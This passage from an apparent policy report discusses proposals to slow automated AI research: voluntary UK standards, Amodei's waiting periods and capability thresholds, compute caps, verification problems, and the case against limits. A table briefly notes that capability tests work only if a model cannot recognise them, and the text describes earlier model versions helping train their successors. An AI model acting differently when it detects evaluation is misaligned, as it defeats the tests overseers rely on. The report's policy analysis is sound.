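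In a letter to the prime minister on the same day, the AI Security Institute promised draft standards within weeks. Inc. Russia reports that these will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The standards will be voluntary. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it wasn't trying to impose requirements on developers, though good practice could later become formal standards. This should make companies more willing to help write the standards, but it leaves the competitive problem unsolved, because a company that ignores a voluntary standard saves the time compliance would take.

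Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for urgent international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives him a place to seek that agreement.

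### Proposals to slow the process

Some proposals would slow the research itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace", or control the speed of, automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that the letter's claims include that companies are close to full automation and that it would bring serious risks. They find evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but think it is less clear how much full automation would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be.

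Amodei took up the idea in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the US coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. His November sequel adds principles for a law, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels, which Amodei doesn't specify, if safety had not improved to match.

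Lifland and others have proposed capping the computing power that companies use for capability research and requiring a delay before a new model may do AI research. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each further step.

| Proposal | How people would get more time | What an inspector could check |
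|---|---|---|
| The employees' letter | Governments could slow research together if they judged it necessary | This depends on the agreement they reach |
| A delay before a new model does AI research | People could test the model before it helps build its successor | Records of which model worked on which project |
| Capability thresholds | Training would wait until safety had caught up | Test results, provided the model can't recognise the tests |
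| A cap on computing power for capability research | Agents could run fewer experiments, leaving fewer to review | The number of chips, and records of what they ran |
| A limit on AI's lead over people | Each further step would wait for new safeguards | A measure of that lead, which nobody has yet agreed on |

Inspectors can count chips and estimate a data centre's electricity use from outside, but they need access to internal records to tell whether a particular chip is running safety or capability research. Even a simple computing cap therefore depends on embedded evaluators or something like them. Agreements between rival countries are even harder to verify, because neither side would give the other's inspectors that much access. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

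### What a waiting period would cost

A 14-day wait doesn't set research back by 14 days, because people can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, then

time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 30 days |
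| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

So a waiting period slows research only a little when each new model adds little to it, and slows it most when the feedback loop is strong. This is useful because governments might have to adopt the rule before they know how strong the loop is.

The length of the wait still matters, because waiting only helps if people can learn something during it. METR's team spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the company's research as a whole, which takes longer than testing one model. Even so, 14 days would hardly be enough to investigate a surprising test result, repeat the experiment and argue about what it meant. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would allow much more.

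A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, since Amodei's proposed law covers only models that are much more capable than the last. A model can affect its successor even before its own training ends. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball quotes OpenAI's account of how early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped the team improve the training of later ones. A waiting period that began when training ended would not cover this, so the rule would have to include unfinished versions, and inspectors would need records of how the company used them.

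Critics of Amodei's plan want it to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is helping to drive the race whose dangers it wants to reduce, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

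The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, reacted badly to the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The companies can still adopt short waits on their own, as Anthropic has, but they are unlikely to accept long ones if they expect foreign rivals to catch up.

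### The case against limiting AI's use in research

Dean Ball thinks governments should not ban weak recursion, in which AI is an important input to making better AI but people stay in control. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he wrote that the debate should be about how automation happens, not whether it will. He still thought automation would change the field enough to justify "targeted policy action", and he worried that it would happen almost entirely out of public view.

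A broad limit on AI in research would also restrict work that makes AI safer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that cost about $4 an hour reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small models. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Claude is helping to replace outside software that the company doesn't want to depend on. Without that help, Anthropic might need longer to meet the standard it set for starting its next training run.

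Rules that slow AI research could also slow other sciences. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of calculation, in a loop with no human input between rounds. A ban that covered only AI research would still allow such work, but a rule that delayed new models would also delay the research scientists could do with them.

The usual reply is to exempt safety work, as Amodei does. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability arrives in month 24 and the protection against it in month 36. If a rule makes all research take 50% longer, they arrive in months 36 and 54, and the unprotected time grows from 12 months to 18. If only the dangerous research takes 50% longer, both arrive in month 36 and there is no unprotected time.

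That reply works only if someone can tell the two kinds of research apart. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and more useful as a researcher. A company under pressure would have a reason to call such a project safety research, and an inspector might find it hard to prove otherwise. A waiting period limits the damage from mistakes in either direction, because safety researchers who don't get an exemption can still use the previous model.

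In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues suggest shifting resources instead of stopping work. Governments would define in advance when automated research is likely to bring severe risks. If companies reached that point, governments would give them incentives to move people and chips from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would preserve much of what Ball wants to protect. It would require the same judgement about how to classify research, but a company that misclassified a borderline case would lose only an incentive and could still do the work.

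They are still not sure that slowing research would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly or let a few companies use the rules to gain power. They therefore recommend starting with steps that would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as giving governments more information about it and hiring people who can interpret that information. They argue that their plan for slowing the research would be impossible without this preparation.
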